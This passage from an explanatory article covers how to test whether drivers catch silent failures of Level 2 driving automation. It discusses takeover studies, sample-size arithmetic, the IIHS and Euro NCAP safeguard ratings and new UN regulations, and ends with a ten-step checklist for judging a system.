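Researchers can steer participants toward a motorcycle eight times only in a simulator, where they can repeat a failure exactly and let it end in a crash. But participants know they can't get hurt, and in a fixed simulator like the one at Delft, they don't feel the car brake or swerve.

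On a test track, drivers experience a real car and real forces, usually with soft dummies in place of people. They still know they are in a test, and Wang and Zhou describe such studies as small and scripted. A track is most useful for questions that depend on force and movement, such as whether a driver can overcome the steering motor.

Studies on ordinary roads show what drivers do when nobody has told them to expect a failure. But failures are rare, and researchers can't stage dangerous ones in traffic. The MIT-AVT study, one of the larger recordings of everyday driving, covered 122 people and 511,000 miles (about 822,000 km). If a dangerous silent failure occurred once every 100,000 km, a rate invented for illustration, the study would contain about eight.

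### Takeovers in everyday driving

Wang and Zhou avoided some of this difficulty by collecting takeovers of every kind. Their November 2026 analysis uses 16,446 clips from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. Each clip covers 10 seconds before and 10 seconds after the automation switched off.

Laboratory studies mostly examine drivers responding to a takeover request in an emergency. Wang and Zhou looked at takeovers in everyday driving, about 60% of which were for turns, lane changes, or stops at lights and signs. They excluded these and studied 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another vehicle.

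In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation switched off. This early action has limited significance, because the median lead was only 0.08 seconds and pressing the brake often switches the system off. However, a tester who starts timing at the switch-off will miss the beginning of these drivers' responses.

The danger usually lasted longer than the handover. Wang and Zhou counted a conflict as resolved when the car stopped closing on the vehicle ahead or the time to collision returned to its earlier level. When the gap was closing at the switch-off, conflicts took a median of about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter lasted more than 5 seconds. Drivers generally braked harder than the situation required, so a falling time to collision did not mean they were failing to cope.

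Drivers also seemed to judge the car against their own driving. Wang and Zhou fitted a model to how people braked after taking over, then applied it to the seconds before the takeover. The model is based on looming, the closing speed divided by the gap. When looming exceeded what the model predicted for a human driver, each extra 0.01 per second raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter-second by about 20%. Including this difference improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly, but the result fits the idea that drivers step in when the car brakes later than they would.

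The researchers also reviewed 749 safety-critical cases. In 323 of them the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, and in 97 of those the vehicle was clearly visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. Some of these may have been silent failures of perception, but the recordings can't confirm this because they don't include the internal data that factory-fitted systems used to choose which vehicle to follow.

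The clips don't show the driver, so they can't be used to check whether people were watching the road. They also begin with a takeover, so they provide little information about drivers who noticed nothing. The contributors may be unusual too, since many had chosen to record their drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The data are therefore best for studying how drivers intervene, and a trial with staged failures is still needed to measure how often drivers fail to intervene.

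### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that drivers miss fewer than 1% of silent failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a miss, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If each of the 24 people in the Delft experiment had met one failure and caught it, the result would have shown only that the miss rate was below about 12%.

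The manufacturer also needs a miss rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 trials is only 22%. A plan that allows one miss needs about 470 trials.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated trials on one driver are not. Suppose one driver in 20 never notices a silent failure and the others always do, so the true miss rate is 5%. If a manufacturer gets its 300 trials by testing 10 drivers 30 times each, there is a 60% chance that all 10 are drivers who notice failures, in which case the manufacturer will wrongly conclude that the miss rate is below 1%. With 300 different drivers, this would almost never happen.

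This kind of clustering also affects everyday data. Wang and Zhou allowed for it when they calculated how often the time to collision fell further after the switch-off. Their 2,031 takeovers provided about as much information as 920 independent ones, judging by the width of their uncertainty range.

Warning participants about failures causes a separate problem, which testing more drivers can't fix. The Delft researchers told participants that the automation might cause collisions, and participants then met a failure on every automated trip. Testing three hundred different drivers this way would show how often warned drivers miss a failure, but not how often ordinary owners do. Researchers should therefore count only each driver's first failure, and the driver should not be expecting it. If an ethics board agrees, they can describe the study in general terms beforehand and explain its purpose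 afterwards.

### The IIHS safeguard ratings

Buyers and regulators can rarely run trials like these, so they depend on outside checks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, rates how well Level 2 cars keep their drivers involved. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) describes Version I of the method, which is still current.

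In IIHS tests, a driver tries to use the automation with cheesecloth over their face, while looking down at the steering wheel, and while holding a foam block the size of a phone. In one test the driver also hangs a weight on the wheel. IIHS runs most tests three times and counts the worst result. For a good rating on attention reminders, the car must give two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then add a third kind or start an emergency slowdown within 20 seconds.

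IIHS converts the results in seven categories into demerits. A total of up to 9 is rated good, up to 29 acceptable and up to 49 marginal. A poor rating for driver monitoring adds 30 demerits. A poor rating for safety features, for example because the automation can run without a seat belt fastened or with emergency braking off, adds 50, which is enough to make the system poor overall.

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reported that one of 14 systems was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The best, Lexus's Teammate, had 21 demerits on the protocol's scale. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* lists the same 14 systems, all on cars from the 2021 to 2024 model years. IIHS (2026) announced no new safeguard ratings between May and October, so a buyer of a newer car may find no rating for it.

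Ford's BlueCruise shows why the rating categories should be read separately. It was rated poor overall, with 73 demerits, but 50 of those were for safety features. Its attention reminders were rated good and its driver monitoring acceptable, although the NTSB later found serious weaknesses in that monitoring. In the IIHS test, the driver looks down continuously, whereas the driver in San Antonio kept glancing up, which reset the timer. The tester also keeps the foam block well below the windscreen and out of the camera's line of sight, unlike the object in the Philadelphia driver's hand.

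### Euro NCAP's grades

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* (2026), now in version 1.2, grades both how much the car helps and how well it keeps the driver engaged. Each part is worth up to 100 points, and only the lower of the two scores counts. Up to 100 points for safety backup, which covers system failures, unresponsive drivers and collision avoidance, are then added:

total = min(vehicle assistance, driver engagement) + safety backup.

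Suppose a car scores 95 for assistance, 60 for engagement and 85 for backup. Its total is 145, which is rated "good" (140 or more). Better steering or cruise control would not raise the total, but raising engagement to 80 would bring it to 165, which is rated "very good" (160 or more). The rule makes sense for Level 2, where more capable automation can make drivers watch the road less.

Driver monitoring makes up a quarter of the engagement score. The rest covers what the manufacturer tells buyers, how clearly the car shows whether the automation is on, and how easily the driver can override it. A system name containing "assist" earns 10 points, while one containing "auto" or "pilot" earns none. The engagement points are added together, so clear displays can partly offset weak monitoring.

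The grade stays separate from Euro NCAP's star rating, but a car with assisted driving now gets no driver-monitoring points towards its stars unless it earns at least half the points for driver monitoring and at least half of those for collaboration between driver and car. Euro NCAP's definition of distraction also includes repeated short glances and phone use, so its tests are closer than the IIHS tests to what happened in San Antonio.

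### The new UN regulation

UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 cars. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted a new regulation for systems that do all of the driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs gives its number as 185 and lists cars, buses and lorries among the vehicles it covers, so its scope is much broader than the lane-driving systems of Regulation 157. Countries have six months to object before it can take effect.

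The regulation requires a safety case and a safety management system, which is the manufacturer's process for finding and controlling risks. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a parallel global technical regulation that also calls for virtual, track and real-world tests, and monitoring once vehicles are on the road. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* notes that the framework covers vehicles that can operate without a fallback user.

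If a car relies on a user to take over, its safety case will need evidence that ordinary people can do it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the last changes before the UN rules were adopted altered the requirements for fallback and data recording, so designers should take the provisions on users from the adopted text, not earlier drafts. Approval will not establish whether a system is safe in use. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation's Stefano Ammirati calls the rules a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

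### A checklist for judging a system

1. List the failures in which the driver is the only safeguard, and work out how many seconds the driver has in each. If drivers need longer than that, reject the design, however good its warnings are.
2. Test tracking by changing one reason at a time. Lower the speed limit, put a cyclist at the edge of the lane, or have the driver steer gently to one side, and check that the car responds.
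3. Test tracing by naming the person who would answer for each failure. Check that this person knew about the limit and could have prevented the harm.
4. Look up the outside ratings for the exact model and software version, category by category. A poor rating is a reason to stop, but a good one does not replace the remaining steps.
5. Try to defeat the driver monitoring with repeated short glances and with a phone held at the top of the steering wheel.
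6. Choose the main measure, the pass mark and the number of drivers before the trial begins.
7. In a simulator, give each driver one silent failure that they don't expect. Keep recording until the danger has passed, and count crashes and needless takeovers.
8. On a test track, check that drivers can overcome the steering motor and that the car's braking doesn't startle them into a worse response.
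9. Ask drivers how much control they felt, and compare their answers with what they did. Investigate any design that feels better but leaves them less time.
10. Follow the system on ordinary roads for months, recording the distance driven and the failures that nobody caught as well as the takeovers. After any software update that changes how the car drives or warns, return to the first step.
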